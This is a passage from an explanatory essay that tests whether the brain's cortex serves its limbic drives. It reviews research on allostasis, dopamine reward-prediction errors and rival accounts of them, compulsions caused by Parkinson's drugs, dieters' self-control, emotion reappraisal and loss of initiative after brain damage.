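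Merker thinks either the cortex or more primitive mechanisms can control behaviour. He says the cortex is temporarily in command when a person deliberately resists a temptation, and the more primitive mechanisms take over when fear, hunger or pain becomes too strong. He therefore distinguishes being "higher" in intelligence from being "higher" in control. Musk's analogy needs this distinction, but on Merker's account control can pass back and forth, so the limbic system is not permanently in command.

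### Allostasis and the upkeep of one body

On another view, the cortex and the limbic system both serve the body, rather than one serving the other. In 1988 the neuroscientist Peter Sterling and the epidemiologist Joseph Eyer introduced the term "allostasis" for regulation that prepares the body for a need before it arises. For example, blood pressure starts to rise before a person stands up, which helps prevent fainting. A thermostat, by contrast, turns on the heating only after the room gets cold. Sterling and Barrett both regard allostasis as the brain's central task. Barrett compares it to running a budget for water, salt, glucose and other resources, and sees thinking, feeling and perceiving as ways of keeping the budget healthy.

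Hunger neurons go quiet at the sight of food, which fits this theory well. The mouse's blood contains no new nutrients at that point, so the neurons must be responding to a forecast. They also respond to cues the mouse has learned to associate with food, so learning affects the hypothalamus too. The insula also seems to make forecasts. Neuroscience News' *Making sense of the self* reports that in the follow-up study on the insula, food and water cues briefly produced activity patterns that the researchers interpreted as simulations of the body's future state.

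On this view, the cortex and the hypothalamus work together to keep the body alive, rather than the cortex serving the hypothalamus. The cortex may respond to every signal from the hypothalamus, but it does so because both depend on the same body, and the cortex will die if the body does.

Allostasis is more convincing as an explanation of why brains evolved than as a description of everything people want, since a brain that evolved because it kept bodies alive can still have other aims. A hunger striker predicts the effects of starvation quite accurately and still refuses food. Parents go without sleep for years to look after their children. Sterling and Barrett could answer that evolution favours regulation that helps animals reproduce as well as survive, which covers the parents, and that a brain that usually protects the body can sometimes put it at risk. But if the theory allows for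 every exception, it no longer predicts what any particular person will try to do.

### Which kind of service the evidence supports

The mouse experiments mainly support the claim that the cortex serves lower brain regions in the sense that it takes its aims from them. Activating a few hundred neurons in the hypothalamus made mice seek food they did not need. Activating hunger neurons also made them use learned skills to get food, and restored the insula's response to pictures that signalled food. The cortex can therefore serve a drive even when the body does not benefit, and in the experiments by Krashes and Koda the mice eventually gained extra fat. Allostasis, by contrast, is mostly a theory about benefit, which it describes as mutual.

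The evidence for command is mixed. The mice in Allen's experiment drank even though activity in their medial prefrontal cortex still matched that of a sated mouse, so the cortex seems to have been overruled. But they waited for the right odour before licking, as they had when naturally thirsty. The thirst neurons had made water worth seeking again, while the rest of the brain determined how to get it. These experiments reveal little about training, since the first artificial hunger worked without any. That question depends largely on dopamine, a chemical that helps animals learn from rewards.

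The idea that the cortex serves the limbic system is most likely to be true for hunger and thirst. An animal that had to learn from experience that it needed water might die before it learned, so there was strong selection pressure for these drives to be innate. Musk's wish to understand the universe is a much harder case. Nobody has found neurons in the hypothalamus that switch it on, and experiments on mice are little help in looking for them.

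## How dopamine ties learning to drives

Hunger can make a mouse seek food without any training, but the mouse still has to learn that pressing a lever brings pellets. People have far more to learn, such as how to earn money and buy food with it. If the cortex serves drives in the sense that drives train it, some signal must connect this learning to the body's needs, so that an animal repeats whatever met them. Dopamine is the best candidate. Most neurons that make dopamine are in two neighbouring clusters in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem. They release it mainly in the striatum, part of the basal ganglia.

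### Reward as a reduction in need

Behaviourist psychologists defined reward as what animals seek, which made it circular to say that animals seek reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, tried to escape the circle by defining reward in terms of the body. Body temperature, blood sugar and the saltiness of the blood each have a set point, the level at which the body works best. In their theory, drive is the distance between the body's present state and its set points, and the reward from eating or drinking something is the amount by which it reduces that distance:

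reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose a mouse's energy has a set point of 10 and is now at 6. A meal worth 3 raises it to 9, which cuts the deficit from 4 to 1, so the reward is +3. If the mouse starts at 9, the same meal takes it from 1 below the set point to 2 above it, so the reward is −1. The meal is now a punishment because the mouse needed less food.

In this simple version, a meal of 3 gives the same reward of +3 whether the mouse starts at 6 or at 2. Real animals work harder for food the hungrier they are, so Keramati and Gutkin let drive rise increasingly steeply as the deficit grows. If drive rose with the square of the deficit, the meal would give a reward of 15 to a mouse starting at 6 (16 − 1) and 39 to one starting at 2 (64 − 25). Such a curve also makes animals avoid taking risks with their food supply, because one severe shortage raises drive more than several mild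 ones. With suitable settings, a strong need also reduces the reward from meeting a different one, which fits the finding that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximizes its total reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points, provided it values later rewards less than earlier ones. A mouse at its set point that lets its energy fall by 3 and then eats its way back receives rewards of −3 and then +3. If the two count equally, the mouse has lost nothing by starving itself, however dangerous that was. If the delay cuts the second reward by a tenth, to 2.7, the total is −0.3, and the mouse has a reason not to go hungry.

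The theory also covers needs that have not arisen yet. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, every day for eight days. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated animals that learned from drive reduction did the same. Sterling and Eyer called this kind of forecasting allostasis. Keramati and Gutkin add that animals should also be able to learn deliberate preparations, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold.

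Digestion is slow, yet dopamine neurons respond to food at once. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what the food will do for the body, then calculates reward from that estimate. They cite an experiment in which thirsty birds readily pecked a key that delivered water to the mouth but showed no interest in a key that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, even though water quenched their thirst by either route. Conversely, animals work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no usable energy. Even a basic drive therefore trains an animal through a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the body needs.

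Most of this support comes from simulations of older experiments, but researchers have also measured dopamine directly as an animal's needs change. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) let rats fill up on either solid food or sugar solution, then offered them choices between the two. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, the lower front part of the striatum, fell for whichever one the rats had just filled up on. After they filled up on solid food, it rose for the sugar solution. When the rats were hungry again, the original pattern returned. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the drive-reduction theory to salt, where the dopamine response also depends on how much the animal needs salt.

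The theory fits food, water, salt and warmth, which the body can have too much or too little of. It's much harder to say what the set point would be for curiosity or love.

### Learning from surprise

An animal also has to work out which of the many things that happened before a meal led to it. In the 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin discovered that animals don't always learn to link two events when one comes shortly before the other. If a rat has already learned that a light signals food, and a sound is then added to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. This effect, called blocking, occurs because the rat already expects food when the light comes on, so the food doesn't surprise it into learning about the sound.

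The measure of surprise that matters here is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto gave it a form that works from moment to moment:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here δ (delta) is the error, and r is the reward that has just arrived. V(now) is the value of the situation the animal is leaving, meaning all the future reward it expected from there, and V(next) is the value of the situation it is entering. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the animal corrects V(now) by adding a fraction of the error, and that fraction is called the learning rate.

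Suppose a tone always comes before the meal from the earlier example, and the mouse is at a state of 6 each time, so the meal earns +3. For simplicity, let γ be 1 and the learning rate be 0.5, and assume the mouse expects nothing further after the meal. The error at the meal is then 3 minus the tone's current value, and each update adds half of that error to the tone's value.

| Pairing | Value of tone before | Error at the meal | Value of tone after |
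|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Third | 2.25 | 0.75 | 2.625 |

Each time, the meal produces a smaller error and the tone a larger one. The mouse can't predict when the tone will sound, so on the fourth occasion the tone produces an error of 2.625 and the meal one of only 0.375. If no meal follows, the error is 0 − 2.625 = −2.625, and the tone loses half its value.

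Value can spread further back in the same way. If pressing a lever turns on the tone, pressing it gains value from the tone, although the food at the end is the only original reward. This could explain how an animal comes to work hard at something that meets no need in itself. People work for money, for example, and a long enough chain of such lessons might connect a bodily need to a career.

The drive affects the calculation through r. If the mouse had been nearly full, at a state of 9, r for the meal after the third pairing would have been −1, and the error would have been −3.625. After a few such meals, the mouse would learn to ignore the tone.

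### The signal in monkeys and rats

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in almost exactly this pattern. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and did not react to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice should have come. Nothing happened at that moment to trigger the drop, so the monkey's brain must have been keeping track of the time.

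Between 55 and 80 percent of the dopamine neurons behaved this way. They responded similarly to a morsel of apple and to juice, but did not fire in response to puffs of air to the hand. The signal therefore seems to carry information about how much better or worse things went than expected, and very little about what happened. Hunger and thirst can share such a signal.

Recordings alone can't prove that dopamine causes learning. Researchers had known for decades that blocking dopamine with drugs or destroying the neurons that release it disrupts learning from reward, but *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a 2025 review, points out that these methods were not specific to particular cells or pathways and that the drugs acted over long periods. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) used light to trigger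 a brief dopamine burst at the right moment, to find out whether it would teach an animal anything.

Steinberg and colleagues used Kamin's blocking procedure. Rats first learned that a tone signalled sugar water, and then a light came on together with the tone. Ordinarily the rats would have learned little about the light, because they already expected the sugar. The researchers made the rats' dopamine neurons fire for one second as the sugar arrived, as if it were unexpected. When the light later came on by itself, these rats spent more time at the sugar port than rats that had received the same stimulation at other times. The difference was clear on the first test trial but weaker over all the trials, perhaps because the light was no longer followed by sugar.

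In another experiment, they replaced the sugar with plain water. Most rats soon lost interest in the tone, but rats kept responding to it if the researchers stimulated their dopamine neurons as the water arrived. These rats were still quicker to reach the port the next day, without stimulation. The team also tested whether stimulation made a drink more attractive. Rats that liked two flavours of sugar water equally did not come to prefer the one they drank during stimulation. The burst of dopamine seems to have changed what the rats learned about the tone, without changing how much they valued the drink.

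### How a lesson in the striatum reaches the cortex

Neurons in the striatum receive signals from the cortex at synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. According to *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice*, dopamine's teaching signal changes the strength of these synapses. In 2014 Sho Yagishita and colleagues tested how the timing of dopamine affects this change. They activated single synapses on striatal neurons in slices of mouse brain and released dopamine at different times. The synapses grew if dopamine came within about two seconds after they were active, but not if it came before or much later. A burst of dopamine can therefore reach a large part of the striatum and still strengthen only the connections that an animal was using just before something went well.

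The striatum affects the cortex indirectly. It sends signals through other parts of the basal ganglia to the thalamus, which sends signals back to the cortex. The last stage of the basal ganglia normally inhibits the thalamus. One kind of striatal neuron weakens this inhibition and another strengthens it, so the striatum can help one pattern of cortical activity continue while suppressing others.

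In 1986 Garrett Alexander, Mahlon DeLong and Peter Strick described at least five such loops running side by side. One controls body movements and another controls eye movements. The rest return to frontal areas involved in planning, judging value and motivation, including the orbitofrontal and cingulate cortex. If all the loops work similarly, dopamine could train a person's choice of what to think about, just as it trains her choice of movements. A woman wondering what to cook might think of an omelette first because her last few turned out well. The evidence that the loops help select movements is much stronger than the evidence that they select thoughts, since researchers can see and measure movements.

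In this arrangement, much of the training happens outside the cortex. The cortex has to represent the eggs, the pan and the possible recipes, but synapses in the striatum may store much of what has been learned about which plans worked.

### Too little dopamine and too much

In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter bred mice whose dopamine neurons could not make dopamine. The mice seemed normal at birth, but within a few weeks they barely moved, ate or drank, and they starved with food within reach. They could still chew and swallow food placed in their mouths. A daily injection of L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, kept them alive. For several hours after each dose they moved about and fed themselves, then stopped. Palmiter's group later used a virus to restore dopamine production in part of the striatum, and the mice then fed themselves without L-dopa.

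These mice had a hypothalamus and a cortex and badly needed food, but they no longer acted on the need. They hardly moved, so they may have lost the ability to start almost any action, rather than hunger in particular. But they revived with each dose and then relapsed, which shows that dopamine is needed for more than learning, since an animal that has already learned to eat still needs it to go and eat.

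Parkinson's disease gradually kills dopamine neurons, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. Some patients who had never gambled much start gambling compulsively after starting these drugs. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a survey of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. They found problem gambling in 5.0 percent, compulsive buying in 5.7 percent, binge eating in 4.3 percent and compulsive sexual behaviour in 3.5 percent. Among patients taking an agonist, 17.1 percent had at least one of these problems, compared with 6.9 percent of the others. A survey can't prove that the drugs were responsible, but the compulsions often fade when doctors reduce the dose or stop the drug, which is good evidence that the drugs cause them.

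The prediction error offers a plausible explanation. When a bet loses, dopamine should dip, which should make the next bet less tempting. A drug that keeps stimulating the receptors could hide the dip, so the patient would still learn to gamble from her wins but would not learn to stop from her losses. In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues found a pattern like this in a simple laboratory game. Patients who had taken their dopamine medication learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones, and those who had not taken it learned more from the bad ones.

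A patient who gambles compulsively can still plan. She may open a second bank account, hide the statements and work out how much she can lose before her husband notices. She is using her intelligence to satisfy an urge that a tablet produced, which supports Musk's claim that a capable cortex will serve whatever drives it. Her case also shows that the cortex can serve a drive without benefiting the person.

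### Wanting and liking

Dopamine is probably not the brain's pleasure chemical, despite its popular reputation. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, which is being drawn to a reward or a reminder of it, from liking, which is the pleasure of having it. He measures liking in animals by filming their faces. Rats and human babies both lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

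In 1998 Berridge and Terry Robinson reported on rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum. The rats would not feed themselves, but when sugar solution ran into their mouths they licked their lips as much as healthy rats did. Rats with raised dopamine work harder for sugar but don't seem to enjoy it more. Pleasure appears to depend more on the brain's own opioids, acting in a few small areas, including part of the nucleus accumbens. Wanting and liking usually go together, but an addict may crave a drug that no longer gives her much pleasure.

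Wanting can also change without new learning. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats hated the water and kept away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, even though they had not yet tasted salt in their new condition.

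The formula for the prediction error can't explain this by itself, because the lever's stored value was negative and, under the formula, only new experience could correct it. The rats' brains must have combined the learned link between the lever and salt with the body's new need for salt. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory with an account of how the brain adjusts learned values to suit the body's current state. The result makes the hold of drives on behaviour look stronger than it would if they acted only through training, because a drive can also put old knowledge to a new use immediately.

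The same distinction complicates the experiments on learning. In most of them, researchers judge what an animal has learned by how eagerly it responds to a cue, but dopamine might also affect that eagerness directly. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does.

### Rival accounts of the signal

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) write in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors is probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They also think the field may be moving toward a new theory, partly because dopamine neurons are more varied than the early recordings suggested. The classic pattern is clearest in the neurons that connect the ventral tegmental area, one of the two midbrain clusters, to the nucleus accumbens,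 and many others behave differently. Some results that don't fit the prediction error theory require only a small change to it. For example, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens climbs steadily as a rat approaches a reward it fully expects, which the theory can allow for if value rises steeply enough near the goal. Other results seem to contradict the theory's basic assumptions.

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that animals learn by looking backwards. On their account, an animal that gets a reward recalls what came before it and checks whether that event precedes rewards more often than expected by chance. They propose that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth finding. Most older experiments can't distinguish this theory from the theory that dopamine signals a prediction error, so the team designed eleven tests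 for which the two theories make different predictions.

In the simplest test, mice that had never tasted sugar solution received drops of it at random times, every 12 seconds on average. If dopamine signals surprise, the response should have been largest for the first drops and then shrunk a little as the mice came to expect sugar in that place. Instead, it grew in every mouse. The mice had licked up the sugar eagerly from the first drop, so they weren't slowly acquiring a taste for it. In another test, mice learned that sugar came three seconds after a tone, and the researchers then permanently lengthened the delay to nine seconds. The mice soon learned to wait longer. A more distant reward should be worth less, so the dopamine response to the tone should have fallen, but it didn't. When the sugar stopped coming, the mice stopped licking at the tone, but the tone kept triggering dopamine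 long afterwards.

Supporters of the prediction error have responded with their own tests, but the dispute remains unsettled. Suppose a bell comes before every meal, and then extra meals start to arrive without it, though food still follows every bell. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weakened an animal's response to the original cue more when they came without a cue than when they followed a different one. They took this as evidence that animals look forward, from cue to reward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, published in January 2026, defends the theory that they look backward, from reward to cue. An animal that treats the two cues as roughly the same would still find that every reward followed a cue, which would protect the original association.

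*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, which appeared in February 2026, gave the backward-looking theory some support. Animals learned more from each reward when the rewards were further apart in time. The usual prediction-error models don't predict this, because they let the modeller choose the learning rate freely, like the 0.5 in the tone example.

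In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) propose that dopamine sets how much an animal learns from an event, but not whether it learns to do more or less of something. Thirsty mice heard a tone and got sweetened water a second after it ended. They learned to collect the water faster, partly by starting to lick before it came. Boosting dopamine on trials when a mouse had licked early led to less early licking, while boosting it only on trials when the mouse had not licked early led to more. The opposite should have happened if dopamine reinforced whatever the animal had just done.

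Coddington and colleagues explain this with a separate signal for how well the mouse performed compared with what it expected. A mouse that licks early is already doing nearly as well as it can, so most of its surprises are disappointments, and extra dopamine makes it learn more from them. But the strength of the stimulation also mattered. When the team boosted dopamine on early-licking trials by much more than a natural reward would, early licking did increase. After about 750 trials, a flash of light that came before a reward-sized burst of dopamine had not come to trigger dopamine itself, but a flash that came before a burst five times as large had. Natural bursts in this task last a fifth of a second or less, while Steinberg's rats received a full second of stimulation, so some of what they learned may reflect an unnaturally strong signal.

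The differences between these rival theories matter less for Musk's comparison than for neuroscience. In both, something innate determines which outcomes are worth learning about, and dopamine helps the rest of the brain learn about them. In Jeong's account, mice look for the causes of events that are already meaningful to them, and some events, such as the taste of sugar, are meaningful from birth. In Coddington's, mice get better at collecting water because they are thirsty.

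*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious exception. The researchers trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. In the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, dopamine on one side of the brain rose when a mouse turned towards the other side. The response shrank as the mice learned to make the same turn reliably after the same sound, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar one. Making the reward larger or smaller than usual did not affect it. The researchers conclude that this dopamine signals an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and what it would be expected to do in that situation. Artificially triggering the signal gradually biased the mice towards repeating the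 choice they had made.

A mouse with only this signal would keep doing whatever it had done before. In the team's computer model, such a learner never did better than chance, while one with reward prediction errors learned the task, and one with both learned it faster. The experiments suggested a similar division of labour. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but it increasingly disrupted the mice's choices after they had passed about 65 percent correct. A habit that starts because it brings rewards can therefore come to depend on a system that does not use reward. Greenstreet and colleagues cite earlier work on the corresponding part of the striatum in primates, where such habits lasted more than 100 days without reward. Some of what a brain does may therefore persist only because it used to serve a drive.

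### What the cortex learns without reward

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander for ten days through a maze with no food in it. On the eleventh day they put food at the end. By the next day these rats were making as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there every day. The first group had learned the layout before there was any food, but had no reason to use it until the food appeared.

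Human infants learn without reward too. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-old babies two minutes of an invented language, in an even stream with no pauses between words. Nobody fed or praised the babies for learning the words. Afterwards they listened longer to sequences that crossed word boundaries than to the words themselves. They could only have told the two apart by noticing which syllables tended to follow which.

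The brain's wiring also suggests that much of the cortex learns without dopamine. Dopamine fibres are dense in the striatum but far sparser in most of the cortex. In rodents, the cortical fibres are concentrated in the frontal areas. They spread more widely in monkeys and humans, but very few reach the main visual area at the back of the head, so that area probably learns to detect edges and shapes without dopamine.

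Many neuroscientists think that the cortex learns largely by predicting what it will sense next and correcting itself when it is wrong. In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues let mice run on a ball through a virtual corridor whose walls moved past as they ran. When the scene briefly froze while a mouse was still running, some neurons in its visual cortex fired strongly. These neurons seemed to respond to the difference between what the mouse saw and what it should have seen given its running. Whether such errors drive most cortical learning is less certain, but they would be an excellent source of it, because an animal can test its predictions against what it sees and hears at every waking moment, while it may eat only a few times a day.

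Dopamine responds to more than reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release in rats that were learning that one neutral cue predicted another. The release tracked errors in these predictions, and later tracked errors in predictions of reward. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers triggered dopamine just after a cue while rats were learning. The rats learned what followed the cue, whether that was food or another cue, but the cue did not become valuable in itself. If these results are typical, dopamine helps animals learn facts about the world as well as what to pursue, and a burst of it doesn't necessarily mean that a drive is at work.

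### How tightly the drives hold thought

In Byrnes's theory, the cortex builds its model of the world mainly by predicting sensory input, and rewards train what a person does with that model. Two people with the same knowledge of chemistry might use it differently, one to cook and the other to poison someone. Rewards also influence knowledge indirectly, because they affect where people look and how long they stay. A child who finds trains exciting will spend hours watching them and learn a lot about them, although she doesn't need rewards to learn what a train looks like.

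The evidence that drives train the rest of the brain is strong for food and water. The body's needs change the dopamine signal, the signal changes what animals learn, and animals without dopamine don't pursue what they need. Evidence for abstract thought is mostly indirect. It rests on the assumption that the loops through the frontal cortex work like those for movement, and on patients whose plans change when their medication does. Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons also fire in response to new things, though usually only for the first few encounters. This response may be part of how curiosity works.

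The hold that drives do have on the cortex comes only partly from early lessons that an adult could outgrow. Even a cortex that has learned everything it needs to know about finding food still depends on signals from lower brain regions to go and get it. Palmiter's mice stopped feeding themselves each time the L-dopa wore off, and a lack of salt reversed the rats' long-standing dislike of the lever within a day or so.

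But the cortex also acts on those signals. In the formula for the prediction error, only r, the reward, could come straight from the body's needs. The two values depend on what the animal has learned to expect, and Schultz and colleagues suggest that dopamine neurons receive them from the cortex. Jeong and colleagues also mention neurons that run from the orbitofrontal cortex to the ventral tegmental area. Whether a salary pleases or disappoints someone can depend on what she expected, so a person who can change her expectations has some control over the signal that trains her.

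## How the cortex restrains and shapes drives

A woman on a diet can want a slice of cake and not eat it. If her cortex served whichever drive was active, she would eat it. Anyone who accepts step 2 of Musk's argument, that the cortex serves the limbic system, has to explain her restraint. Either another drive outweighed her appetite, or the cortex can sometimes overrule the drives.

### Dieters in a scanner

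*Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System* (Hare, Camerer and Rangel, 2009) reports a study of 37 dieters using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which roughly measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The dieters rated 50 foods for taste and then for health. For each dieter, the researchers picked a food the dieter had rated neutral on both, then asked the dieter to choose between it and each of the other foods. At the end, they drew one of each dieter's choices at random and carried it out, which gave the dieters a reason to answer honestly.

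In a study of 37 dieters, 19 turned down most of the foods they found tasty but unhealthy, while the other 18 chose by taste alone. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner side of the frontal lobes, rose with how much a person wanted the food. This activity reflected both health and taste in the first group, but only taste in the second. The left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, was more active when people resisted a temptation than when they gave in.

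Hare's team concluded that the lateral region adjusts a single value signal in the ventromedial region so that it reflects health as well as taste. Activity in the lateral region did not follow the health ratings, contrary to the prediction of a rival theory in which a patient system and an impatient one calculate separate values and compete. But the team found only an indirect link between the lateral and ventromedial regions, through a third part of the prefrontal cortex.

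All three regions are part of the cortex, so at most one part of the cortex was changing how another part valued food, rather than the cortex overruling the hypothalamus. That would still be a problem for the simplest version of Musk's claim, because a belief about health would be changing what a person wants to eat.

Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Can we have a second helping?*, repeated the experiment with 80 people in the Netherlands. Only six met the original criteria for a self-controller, so the team relaxed the criteria slightly and identified 15. The ventromedial value signal appeared again. It also reflected health in the self-controllers and not in the others, although the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

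The lateral region did not show the expected effect. During successful self-control, it was, if anything, less active in the self-controllers than in the others. The original difference between resisting and giving in reappeared when Scholz and colleagues copied the 2009 method of taking the single most responsive spot in each person's lateral region. But the same method also produced the difference in white matter, the brain's wiring, where no difference should exist, so the method can create the effect by itself. Scholz's team suggests that people who resist cake may find it less tempting to begin with, and so have little to restrain.

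A 2010 experiment by Bernd Figner and colleagues is better evidence that the lateral region matters, because they used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. People then more often chose a smaller sum of money immediately over a larger sum later, but they rated the sums as just as attractive as before. The region seems to help people act on a long-term preference, though perhaps not by changing how much they value the reward, which is how Hare's team had proposed it works.

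This kind of control may also be short-lived. *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* links greater lateral prefrontal activity to changes in food choice that did not last once people stopped focusing on their goal.

### Reappraising a picture

People can also change a feeling by reinterpreting what caused it, which psychologists call reappraisal. In a typical experiment, volunteers see unpleasant pictures, such as a man lying injured in the road. Sometimes they just look, and sometimes they try to reinterpret the picture, perhaps by telling themselves that an ambulance is coming. Then they rate how they feel.

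People report that reappraisal works. In *Pupil dilation predicts individual self-regulation success across domains*, each participant's average rating moved towards neutral. After reappraising unpleasant pictures, participants gave a mean rating of 4.25 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive). But volunteers can guess what the researchers hope to hear, so it would help to see a change in the brain as well.

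*Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing* sets out the usual explanation, that control regions in the prefrontal cortex reduce the amygdala's response. A meta-analysis, *Executive and semantic processes in reappraisal of negative stimuli*, seemed to confirm this. It pooled 13 studies with 272 participants and found that an area including the left amygdala was less active during reappraisal. *Meta-analytic evidence for downregulation of the amygdala during working memory maintenance* also found lower amygdala activity when people tried to weaken an emotion, but no consistent change in ten studies that asked them to strengthen one. Both analyses pooled the locations of effects, which shows where studies agree but not how large the effects are.

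*Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* (Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues, October 2026), a much larger analysis, found that reappraisal had almost no effect on the amygdala's response. It combined 40 datasets with 2,175 participants and compared average brain responses in the four largest studies, which had 730 participants. Unpleasant pictures raised the amygdala's response by 0.16 standard deviations compared with neutral pictures, but reappraising them changed it by only 0.01. Activity in the regions thought to control emotion rose by 0.22 when people merely looked at unpleasant pictures, and by a further 0.37 during reappraisal. Without one unusual dataset, the further rise was only 0.08.

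People who said that reappraisal helped them more tended to show a larger drop in amygdala activity, but the correlation was only 0.08. A single study would need 1,105 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. People's ratings of how much reappraisal helped had no detectable relation to activity in the control regions.

Timing may partly explain the conflicting results. In *Reappraisal-related downregulation of amygdala BOLD activation*, Pierce, Blair and colleagues (2022) found that the amygdala's response fell only late in each trial, not while people were viewing the picture. A more specialised control system might also exist outside the usual regions. A Dartmouth-led study (2024) reported some areas that seem to take part only in regulating emotion.

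People can change how they say they feel, but there is little good evidence that they do it by having the prefrontal cortex quieten the amygdala. The evidence from rats is stronger. In 2002 Mohammed Milad and Gregory Quirk taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with shocks, then briefly stimulated part of the medial prefrontal cortex each time the tone sounded. The stimulation greatly reduced freezing, an innate defensive reaction, even though the rats had not had the chance to learn that the tone was now harmless.

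### Where the will to act comes from

Musk's suggestion that humans could be a "source of will" for AI depends on the idea that will starts in the limbic system, but some patients lose nearly all initiative after damage to the cortex. In akinetic mutism, a person is awake and able to move but does not start to move or speak. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes it as the most disabling of a group of disorders that also includes apathy and abulia (from the Greek for "lack of will").

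Kurukumbi, Dang and colleagues (2014), in *Unique Presentation of Akinetic Mutism and Coexisting Thyroid Storm Relating to Stroke*, describe a 48-year-old woman who had strokes in the arteries supplying the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes. Her eyes moved normally, but she could not respond to instructions. This form of akinetic mutism follows damage to the anterior (front) cingulate cortex and the areas next to it.

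In 1983 Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen reported on a woman who recovered from a similar state. She told them she had been silent because she had nothing to say, not because she was struggling to speak.

*The Frontal Aslant Tract and Supplementary Motor Area Syndrome* reports that fewer patients lost initiative when surgeons removed tumours from the front of the brain but spared the anterior cingulate. Some patients can lose the anterior cingulate on one side and keep their initiative. In *Postoperative Abulia Following Resection of Bilateral Anterior Cingulate Gyrus Glioblastoma*, a 60-year-old man developed abulia, a loss of initiative, after an operation on a tumour that affected both sides. He had already become less talkative and spontaneous before the surgery, so the tumour probably caused some of the loss.

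But damage below the cortex can have the same result. *Free Will, Freedom of Choice and Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* discusses the patient in whom Hugh Cairns first described akinetic mutism in 1941. She was a 14-year-old girl with a cyst in the third ventricle, the fluid-filled space between the two halves of the hypothalamus and thalamus. When her doctors drained the cyst, she began to speak and move again. According to *Abulia following penetrating brain injury during endoscopic sinus surgery*, abulia can also follow damage to the thalamus or the basal ganglia, most often to the part of the basal ganglia called the caudate.

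These patients show that initiative depends on a circuit running through both the cortex and the regions below it, but they don't show where in the circuit initiative begins. Hunger may still arise in the hypothalamus of a patient with akinetic mutism, but without her anterior cingulate she may not ask for food.

Stimulation provides a different kind of evidence from loss of function. In 2013 Josef Parvizi, Michael Greicius and colleagues passed a small current through electrodes in the brains of two people with epilepsy, in a region just behind the front of the cingulate. Quanta Magazine's *Inside a Brain Circuit, the Will to Press On* (2013) reports that one man felt a flushing in his chest and a determination like that of someone preparing to drive through a storm. The other patient described something similar. Sham stimulation had no such effect.

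This result comes from only two patients and is not typical of the cingulate as a whole. In *Function of the Human Cingulate Cortex*, stimulation most often produced bodily sensations, such as numbness, heat or itching. Apps (2018), in *Stimulating cingulate*, points out that the cingulate contains several zones that may do different jobs, so the exact position of an electrode matters a great deal.

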